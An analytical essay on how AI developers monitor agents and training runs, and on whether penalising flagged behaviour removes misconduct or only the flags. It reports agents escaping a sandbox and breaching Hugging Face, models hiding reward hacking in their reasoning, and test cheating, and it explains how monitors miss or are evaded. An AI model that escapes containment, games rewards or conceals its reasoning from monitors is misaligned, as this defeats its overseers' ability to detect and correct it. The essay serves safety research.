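Screening starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to over-flag. A reviewing model then checks what they flag, plus a random 5% of what they don't. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Frontier RL runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

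If that model flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the transcripts, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents, which may need someone to intervene, and for conduct worth studying that poses no immediate danger. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before alerting a person.

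High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. But according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), alerts outside frontier training reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic.

Flags can also affect a whole training run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that staff track flags across training steps and use them to investigate causes and decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. Pausing a run is close to MacDermott's accept-or-reject test, but modifying it and carrying on is closer to training on the flags, especially if staff keep making changes until the flags stop.

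When a single attempt triggers a misalignment monitor during RL, OpenAI's stated policy is to leave the reward unchanged and keep the attempt in the training data. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit rewards while hiding this in their written reasoning, and that the company wants to avoid giving them a reason to hide it.

The group formula for RL shows the benefits and drawbacks of this policy. For example, an agent might make eight attempts at one task. It succeeds honestly in one, cheats through the same loophole in two and gets full reward, and fails in five. The monitor flags one of the cheats and misses the other. The table shows how strongly training reinforces or discourages each attempt.

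| What the developer does | Honest success | Flagged cheat | Missed cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the reward unchanged | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Drops the flagged attempt | +1.58 | 0 | +1.58 |
| Sets the flagged attempt's reward to zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Closes the loophole, so that both cheats fail | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

If the monitor's verdicts don't change the reward, training reinforces cheating as strongly as honest work. But it reinforces visible and hidden cheating equally, so the agent gains nothing by hiding. Dropping or penalising flagged attempts favours hidden cheating, as does discarding flagged trajectories in filtered fine-tuning. Closing the loophole works best because it penalises cheating whether or not the monitor notices it. Someone has to find the loophole first, and flagged logs are a good place to look.

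The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines for RL, published on 29 September 2026, tell developers to tune graders (the programs or models that set the reward) to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. But automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. If a grader took away reward because the model admitted to a hack in its reasoning, the model could get the reward back by leaving out the admission.

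The grader can penalise what the agent does, while the monitor also reads the agent's reasoning but doesn't affect the reward. This separation protects the monitor only if it relies on different evidence from the grader. If both look for the same suspicious commands, an agent that learns to get past the grader will often get past the monitor too.

### Replaying stored incidents

Developers can test a new monitor on stored logs of events that took place before it existed. The best-known case is the Hugging Face incident, which began when agents got out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part and that an internal research model was the main driver.

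OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents.

The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the timings suggest. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also expanded the system after studying the incident, so the replay tested the monitors on a case their designers already knew. One incident also can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms, which affects how quickly people respond to a real one.

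The replay also doesn't show how much the new monitors improve on the old ones, because OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running in the original evaluations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the models lacked the safeguards and automatic review that the company uses in its products. CyberScoop describes an earlier replay in which OpenAI ran its existing auto-review system on some of the stored attempts and found that it would have raised flags. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having any monitor running at all.

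A real incident from September is better evidence. A model in training got online despite being isolated. According to Business Today, the monitors raised an alert in under 15 minutes, and a staff member was investigating three minutes later, while the run was still in progress. OpenAI then paused frontier RL while it strengthened its containment. This time the monitors caught something new, although a company can report only the escapes it knows about.

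The value of replays also depends on keeping verdicts out of rewards. The agents in the July log had not been trained to avoid the new monitors. If OpenAI trained their successors against those monitors, replaying the same log would still produce an alert after 30 minutes, but the result would no longer predict how well the monitors work on the new agents.

A developer can test a new agent by having it continue an old log. *How we measure alignment* describes taking conversations from real use, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tool results using a snapshot of the code and the recorded calls. Every model gets the same realistic starting point, but an agent may behave differently if mistakes in the simulated results reveal that the situation is artificial.

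Outsiders have checked parts of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested an earlier version of the monitoring between 21 July and 11 August and found gaps. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will have access to training data and records of interventions in training, which an outsider would need to check whether verdicts stay out of rewards.

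### Anthropic's review after the fact

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. It covers February to July and raises the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes.

According to Diario TI's summary of the risk report, an automated system reviews transcripts of internal use after the work is done. The monitors are weaker models than the ones they check. Reviewing afterwards can't stop an action, but it is enough for finding patterns, building tests and deciding what to fix. Anthropic says most high-risk internal use happens where this system operates, but gives no percentages.

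Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against a separate monitor that searches the training data for reward hacking. If the monitor finds more hacks in one set of tasks, the company learns that those tasks reward cheating. It would lose that information if models learned to hack in ways the monitor misses. Diario TI reports the policy only for this monitor, so it may not extend to the monitors that review internal use.

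METR reviewed the report in October and agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also found areas with reduced coverage. Keeping verdicts out of training preserves a monitor's independence, but does not address conduct that the monitor never examines.

According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company has also paused its highest-risk RL because of how the training data was teaching its models to act. A pause prevents further reinforcement of misconduct without favouring the hidden kind over the visible kind, but a company can't pause every time a monitor flags an attempt.

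### The cost of leaving misconduct alone

The main objection, which the table above suggests, is that an agent will cheat more if cheating earns reward and the developer leaves that reward in place. This may have happened at OpenAI. Axios reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. Axios' account doesn't establish that the policy on flags was to blame, but it does show that leaving such a reward in place can do harm.

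What the agent learns from cheating may also spread to other tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a misaligned model, after standard training on chat prompts, behaved well in chat evaluations but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Preventing reward hacking was an effective remedy. So was telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable, which almost completely removed the most blatant misbehaviour. Anthropic calls this "inoculation prompting" and says it uses the technique in training Claude. The technique doesn't require a verdict on any particular attempt, so it could reduce the damage from hacks that a developer leaves unpunished.

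Others doubt that training against a monitor is always a mistake. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect signs of good conduct can help produce good conduct, and points to how well current models behave in some important respects. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that iterating, or even training, against detectors can be useful for studying how to remove misalignment, and is more useful the more robust the detector is. MacDermott's example assumed a detector that a small change could fool. If behaving well were easier to learn than fooling the detector, the penalty might work as intended. But a developer usually can't know in advance which is easier, and needs a separate monitor to find out afterwards.

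Keeping verdicts out of training also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will continue to work. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's admission that its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than earlier ones. If future models continue the trend, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current systems can detect many forms of misaligned behaviour. That weakens the case for tolerating misconduct now to preserve the monitor for later.

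The line between using logs and training on them is also less clear than the policy implies. If a monitor's verdict leads an engineer to read a log, find a loophole and close it, the verdict has changed what the next agent will learn. Anthropic gives an example in its assessment of incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It also found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common in newer models, and it suspects that updated training environments caused the change.

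Using a monitor's flags to find and repair loopholes in the training environment is a weak form of training on logs. It is usually better than penalizing the agent for flags, because a repair blocks both visible and hidden cheating. But the monitor still influences which loopholes get repaired, so after many rounds the remaining ones will tend to be those it can't detect, and the flag rate will fall further than the misconduct does. Selection also accumulates across rounds. A team that tries four fixes, keeps the one with the fewest flags, and repeats this thirty times can apply up to 60 bits of selection, compared with three bits for choosing the best of eight runs. The developer therefore needs another monitor whose flags don't guide the repairs, and should consult it only when deciding whether to release the model.

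## Do errors in self-made labels shrink or grow?

An evaluator that learns from its own judgments and an agent that learns from an evaluator's judgments both train on labels that are sometimes wrong. Random mistakes can average out over thousands of examples, as people who favour self-training expect. But if the evaluator keeps getting the same kind of case wrong, each round of training can build on the mistakes of the last, as critics expect. The same evaluator can make both kinds of mistake.

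### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose an evaluator gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random, and a developer runs it five times on each case and takes the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five verdicts are wrong, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k} \approx 5.8\%$$

Training can average out random mistakes even without a vote. If four out of five labels for some kind of case are right, the label that best fits the data is the right one. An evaluator that learns the general pattern instead of memorising each label can therefore become more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

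Suppose the evaluator always approves airline cancellations in which the agent skipped the rule check. Five runs all give the same wrong verdict, so voting doesn't correct it. Training on that verdict then reinforces the mistake, because no example in the data contradicts it.

Most real mistakes fall between these extremes. An evaluator has some chance of error on each case, and a majority vote lowers that chance if it is below 50% and raises it if it is above. Suppose the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time on nine-tenths of its cases and 60% of the time on the rest. In each round, the developer takes the majority of five verdicts on each case and trains the evaluator until it reproduces the majority verdicts perfectly.

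| Chance of a wrong verdict | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases (90% of the total) | 10% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard cases (10% of the total) | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| All cases | 15% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 9.5% |

The first round halves the overall error rate. After that, the easy cases have almost no errors left, and the error rate on the hard cases keeps rising. A developer who compared round 3 with the start would still see the overall error rate fall from 15% to 9.5%. But the evaluator now gives the same wrong verdict on the hard cases nearly every time, so its verdicts no longer vary between runs and nothing marks those cases as doubtful.

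### How confident mistakes earn rewards

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in RL, using models that solve maths problems and reward their own answers. One common rule gives full reward to every attempt that reached the most frequent answer and nothing to the others. The rule makes no mistakes when that answer is right, but it can make many when it is wrong. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which ten reach the same wrong answer, four reach the right one, and two go wrong in other ways. The rule rewards the ten wrong attempts and none of the four right ones, so it gives the wrong reward to 14 of the 16.

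The paper describes such errors with three measures. In a group of $G$ attempts, let $r_i$ be the reward that attempt $i$ received, $r_i^*$ the reward it deserved, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward it would have received from the model's own answers alone. Two of the measures are the noise rate and the self-feedback rate:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*| \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

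The noise rate in the example is 14/16, or 0.875. The self-feedback rate is 1 when the model alone decides its rewards, and falls as other evidence changes them. The remaining measure, the symmetry bias, is the ratio of rewards wrongly withheld to rewards wrongly given. If a model is right in 60% of its attempts, purely random errors would produce a ratio of 1.5. A lower ratio means that a larger share of the errors are rewards for bad work than would be expected by chance.

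To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with known answers and deliberately added errors to the correct rewards. More errors slowed learning and lowered the accuracy the model reached, and with enough errors the training collapsed. For the same number of errors, undeserved rewards did more damage than wrongly withheld ones. In the earlier table for RL, too, the largest push went to a failure accepted by mistake. Tying the rewards to the model's own predictions strengthened good updates where its most common answer was right and bad updates where that answer was wrong. When the model actually set its own rewards, errors accumulated during training and were increasingly undeserved rewards.

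The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with rewards from several sources and tested it on six sets of competition problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Known correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |
| The model judging its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Most common answer | 33.0 | 47.1 |
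| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble of two models | 37.5 | 52.8 |

The paper's own proposal is the ensemble, in which two versions of the model train on different problems and their pooled answers set the reward. Training on different problems helps keep their mistakes different. The reward depends more on the consensus when the models are confident, and the software merges the two models into one at the end. The ensemble scores 37.5%, up from 35.3% for the best earlier method. The paper reports this gain of 2.2 percentage points as a relative gain of 6.2%. The ensemble's score is still close to that of a model trained on correct answers.

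In the last column, however, every model that set its own rewards solved fewer problems in eight attempts than the untrained model did. Only the model trained on correct answers solved more, and the gain was slight. Self-rewarding seems to have made the models more consistent on problems they could often solve but less able to solve those they had solved only occasionally, much as in the five-vote calculation. The ensemble reduced this loss but didn't prevent it. Two versions of one model can't correct a mistake they share, and when their pooled answer was wrong, the rewards were still off by about half of the full reward on average.

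The model that judged its own answers is the closest case to an agent evaluator, and it ended up far worse than with no training. A better judging prompt or a stronger model might have done better, and a wrong answer in maths differs from unsafe conduct. Still, the result counts against training a model with RL on its own unchecked judgments.

### Training on a predecessor's outputs

A model can also pass on a trait, such as flattery, that looks harmless in any single example. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether such traits grow when each model trains on the outputs of the one before. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They started each series by giving a model one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, a habit of giving harmful advice,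 or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each later model showed the trait, on a scale up to 100. They counted the trait as growing if some model from the fourth round onwards scored at least 15 points above the first model.

In supervised fine-tuning, each round started again from the original model and trained it to imitate the previous model's answers. The trait usually persisted or faded, and with larger samples it could last for twenty rounds without growing. It grew in a few settings, but the growth was fragile. The optimism trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and died out when it had 26. When the researchers repeated one such run ten times from the same seeded model, changing only the random numbers, the trait never grew. In a similar test of a sycophancy run, the trait grew in five of ten repeats, but it stopped growing once they retrained the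 seeded model.

Models also wrote free-form documents, and the next model was trained on those. Three of the traits made sense in this format, and growth appeared in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%. The growth persisted under some changes to the training settings, so these cases were probably not all flukes. But in both kinds of training, models whose traits grew usually became less coherent. For example, the model that the judge scored as luckiest mostly produced strings of lucky emojis.

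The result was different when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, marking the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. When each round continued from the latest model, the trait grew reliably and the answers stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences became very short. When each round restarted from the original, the trait mostly did not grow. The paper concludes that restarting eliminates the effect, but its results include an exception in which, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, the trait grew until the second round and then stopped growing.

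Restarting helps because a single round can move the model only so far, whereas continued training adds each move to the previous ones. But it isn't a guarantee. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the formula for preference training implies the following for restarted rounds (this is a calculation, not a finding of the study):

$$\log\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_0} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0} + \text{constant}$$

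Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_j$ is the model after round $j$, and $\beta$ is the constant that keeps training close to its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value the study used, each round would multiply the difference from the original by ten. The restarted models presumably stayed stable because their training stopped well short of this ideal. That would also explain why the exception occurred where each round trained the model harder.

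The study doesn't test evaluators, verdicts, RL or long agent tasks. Its models answered single questions or wrote short documents, and only twelve questions measured each trait. In the preference experiments, the newest model won every comparison by design, with no evaluator choosing between answers. A real evaluator would be less consistent, so it would probably push less strongly in one direction. But an evaluator that consistently favored something the current agent does, such as announcing that it has checked its work, would create the same kind of pressure. Cursor retrains its coding agent on user reactions in a five-hour cycle. If each cycle builds on the last model, this resembles the continued version more than the restarted one.

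### OpenAI's goblins

A case from OpenAI's commercial models suggests how a small bias in a reward can spread. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the models often mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit became noticeable after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, and it increased again with GPT-5.4.

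OpenAI first found that the creature mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, so some of this was expected. OpenAI then compared answers from RL that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

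That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI infers from these measurements that the habit spread from the Nerdy personality to the rest of the model, and that later fine-tuning on the model's own outputs strengthened it. The first inference is reasonable because the two rates rose together, though a shared cause could produce the same pattern. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker. OpenAI doesn't report comparing models trained with and without the recycled outputs, or say how much of the fine-tuning data mentioned creatures. GPT-5.5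 used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The data may have carried the habit, but the biased reward may instead have acted on GPT-5.5 directly, because its training started before OpenAI found the cause.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it also added an instruction to suppress those words. Together, these changes stop the habit whether or not the loop exists, so we can't tell from them which part was responsible.

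As with the sycophancy update to GPT-4o, a reward had favoured something its designers did not intend. Goblins were easy to search for. An evaluator that slightly overrates agents for ending a task with a confident summary has the same fault, but a developer can't find it by searching the log for a single word. To detect it, a developer would have to compare the evaluator's scores with real outcomes, separately for trajectories with and without such summaries.

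### Judges that favour related text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Researchers often measure it by asking the judge to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this method confuses bias with ignorance. A model that couldn't answer the question may be unable to recognise the right answer, even when a different model wrote the wrong one.

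In a control, the judge compared the same right answer with a wrong answer from a third model. Only the judge's extra preference for its own wrong answer counted as self-preference. On a set of exam questions, for example, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer with an average probability of 65%, compared with about 42% for other models' wrong answers. Its self-preference was therefore 23 points, though this result comes from only 58 questions. Across 37,448 comparisons on a range of tasks, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way remained after this correction.

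This result is reassuring about bias, but wrong labels remain a problem. When a judge approves a wrong answer, the training data contains a wrong label whatever the reason, and Llama approved about two in five of other models' wrong answers. Using a judge from another company removes the original judge's preference for its own text, but most of the wrong votes occurred because the judge lacked the correct answer, and preventing those requires a judge that is better at the task.

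Hiding who wrote what is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared on a task with no correct answer when judges didn't know the source. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had made it. An agent's evaluator therefore doesn't need to see the model version in the log.

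Training may strengthen a model's preference for its own text. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning made models better at recognising their own text and more likely to prefer it. But when Roytburg and colleagues reran that study's summary-writing experiments with their own control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own weaker summaries less than other models' weaker summaries. The rerun didn't repeat the fine-tuning, so it is still unclear whether training creates a real bias.

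Preference leakage is a less direct version of the problem, where a judge favours a model that learned from the judge's own text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models compare the students. Their leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

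| Pair of teachers that also act as judges | Leakage, Mistral 7B students (%) | Leakage, Qwen 2.5 14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Leakage was large in both pairs that included Gemini and close to zero in the other. The judges could barely recognise their own students' text when asked, so they were probably responding to style without identifying the source. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

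Leakage also depended on how the student was trained. In a further test with GPT-4o and Gemini, the teachers only chose the better of two answers that they had not written. Preference training on those choices gave a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that had imitated the teacher's own text. A judge's choices apparently carry much less of its style than its writing does. Training an agent on a judge's choices should therefore cause less leakage than training it on trajectories that the judge's model produced.

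A developer should still avoid measuring progress with the evaluator that supplied the training data. Lù and Reddy used programmed checks to grade their web agent's final tests. If they had used Gemini, the agent's teacher, some of the reported gain might have been leakage.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading a training set doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from it. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated when it occurs.

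Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and separators, fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, and asked the student about its favourite animal. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and one version mentioned them in 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher told that it loved wolves.

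The effect was fragile. Students picked up some animals but not others, and those based on Llama 3.1 picked up none. The effect was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standing instructions it had seen in training.

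Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour, but the conditions that favour it are common for agents. Developers often fine-tune evaluators with LoRA, and an agent or evaluator usually sees the same standing instructions in deployment as in training. The original study also found the effect in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service, whose training method isn't public, so the LoRA explanation may not cover every case. None of these experiments tested whether a tendency to misjudge agent trajectories can be passed on this way. Until someone tests that, filtering out visibly bad records is weaker protection than it seems, and developers should also test the trained model's behaviour under the instructions it will run with.

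### Losing the rare cases

Repeated training on model outputs can also make a model lose variety, which researchers call model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, including the rare kinds of misconduct that an evaluator needs to retain. If one kind of misconduct appears in one trajectory in 1,000 and each round trains on 1,000 generated trajectories, a round has a 37% chance of containing no example of it ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). Once that kind is missing, later rounds have no examples to relearn it from unless someone adds outside data.

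Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, show that the usual measure of language quality can improve despite such damage. They trained a very small model for five rounds on biographies that it had partly written itself, continuing from the latest version each time. Its perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), improved in every round, from 16.1 to 10.6. But this was measured on that round's training text, and a model's own writing is easier for it to predict. A measure of the difference in how well it identified men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4. With another way of generating the biographies, this difference rose at first and then fell back to 13.5, so growth wasn't inevitable. The model's score on a general-knowledge test dropped by at least ten points with both methods.

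Restarting from the original model each round doesn't prevent collapse, because the data gets poorer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, restarted two 7-billion-parameter models in each of ten rounds and trained them on the previous round's text. Their measure of how consistently sentences with similar meanings share a similar structure rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. This consistency was sustained when a larger model selected the best 70% of the text by testing whether a reader could recover each passage's content, but not when a random 70% was kept. Filtering by a separate evaluator can therefore protect a self-training loop, as long as the evaluator tests something that doesn't depend on the generator's own preferences.

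### When each side is right

Self-training is most likely to reduce errors when the evaluator is already right more often than not on every important kind of case and its mistakes vary between runs. Repeated verdicts or a second model can then remove many of these mistakes. Restarting each round from the original weights limits any slow drift. Having something outside the model decide which judgments to keep, as in the work by Wang and colleagues, helps more.

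The critics are right when the evaluator is consistently wrong about some kind of case and its verdicts are the only check. More runs make such mistakes look better supported. They are most dangerous when each round builds on the last model, and when the evaluator also rewards the current agent, which can then produce more of the work that the evaluator overrates. The theoretical results for self-rewarding don't help here, since they guarantee confidence rather than correctness.

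A developer can't tell these situations apart by looking at the evaluator's confidence or how often its runs agree. The test has to use labels from another source, and it should report each kind of case separately, because an overall score can improve while one kind gets steadily worse. OpenAI's content-moderation method sends reviewers many texts near the classifier's threshold, which is efficient for training. But a mistake the evaluator has become confident in will be far from the threshold, so reviewers also need a random sample of the verdicts on which every run agreed. If 1% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Counsel's reviewers needed twenty minutes for each customer-service trajectory, and at that rate the sample would take about 100 hours to review. The review is worth repeating every few rounds, since a mistake that was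 occasional in the first round may be nearly certain by the fourth.

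## Does penalising flagged behaviour remove the behaviour or only the flags?

When a developer subtracts reward for each flag, a fall in flags can mean that the agent behaves better, that the monitor catches less misconduct, or both. The developer therefore has to track how often the agent misbehaves as well as how often the monitor flags it. The log records the flags, but measuring misconduct requires ground truth, which real logs seldom contain, so researchers build tasks with a known loophole and have a program count how often the agent uses it.

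The first prominent result came from OpenAI in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model during RL when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning. The signs could disappear faster than the hacking stopped.

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that training which scores only the final output can also make a model's reasoning less informative. OpenAI's rule that graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought therefore reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

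### One low score, two kinds of agent

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a developer can learn very little from a low monitor score. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on short programming problems. The model could see one test for each problem and was rewarded for passing it, while hidden tests checked whether the program worked. Cheating here means passing the visible test and failing a hidden one.

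Two of the monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since a model that cheats on these problems can settle almost at once. One monitor checked at five points in the reasoning and the other at a single early point. Each served as a penalty in three training runs that differed only in random seed. At the end of training, the median monitor score was zero in all six runs.

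| Monitor used as a penalty | Cheating in the best run (%) | Middle run (%) | Worst run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five checks | 15.6 | 88.3 | 93.8 |
| One check | 9.4 | 13.3 | 93.0 |

Without any monitor, the model cheated in 98.4% of attempts, so the penalty worked fairly well in three runs and hardly at all in the other three. The median score was the same in both groups. The average score was no better a guide to cheating. With the single check, the average was lowest in the run that cheated most, so a developer who released the agent with the lowest score would have picked the worst of the three.

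A third monitor, an activation probe, also gave scores close to zero while the model cheated in more than 95% of attempts. This happened because Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at one position in the text but read it at another during training. Its score at the second position was near zero from the start, so the agent had nothing to evade. A developer can catch this kind of fault by checking that the monitor still flags known bad cases inside the training software.

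Six runs are too few to show how often penalties fail, and these runs used a weak setting. According to Zhou and Tao, earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that cheating and evasion are common in this setting, while honest behaviour appears with a larger penalty and a stronger pull towards the original model.

### Plain penalties in ten runs each

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the most detailed study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments and ran each setup with ten seeds. They didn't prompt or fine-tune the model to cheat beforehand.

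In the coding environment, the model could pass by replacing the function meant to test its program. In medical chat, an answer earned full reward for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient had suggested. In biography writing, the reward counted detail twice as heavily as accuracy, and the model learned to invent facts. The model wrote no chain of thought in any of the three tasks, so the monitors could read only its answers or its internal activity.

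One monitor was a judge model, Qwen3-235B, given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. The other was a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception, sycophancy or hallucination. For coding, a run counted as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct solutions, or if the model had almost entirely stopped producing correct solutions.

With plain penalties, most coding runs still ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues then closed the loophole and tested what the models could solve without it. Models trained against the judge did slightly better than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe did slightly worse. Both groups did far worse than a model trained without the loophole.

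Some of this failure needs no evasion to explain it. Let $s$ be the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem, $r$ the monitor's recall, $f$ its false positive rate, and $w$ the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing. An honest attempt earns $s - wf$ on average and a hack earns $1 - wr$, so honesty pays better only if

$$w\,(r - f) > 1 - s$$

When hacking took hold, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly, so the right-hand side was 0.65. In a test before training, Wong and colleagues' coding probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other attempts. With a penalty equal to the reward ($w = 1$), the left-hand side is 0.41, which is less than 0.65, so hacking would have earned more on average than honest attempts even if the agent had never adapted to the probe.

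### Monitors that make random mistakes

To see how much the kind of mistake matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, so the left side of the inequality is 0.8 and honesty is the better strategy. At 70% accuracy, the left side is only 0.4. Yet the simulated monitors at both accuracy levels matched or beat real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

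This is probably because an agent can't learn anything from random mistakes. If a real monitor keeps missing one kind of hack, the agent gets more reward from that kind and produces more of it. Accuracy on a stored log is therefore a poor way to choose a monitor for training. It measures how often the monitor errs on past behaviour, but not whether its errors follow a pattern that the agent could learn.

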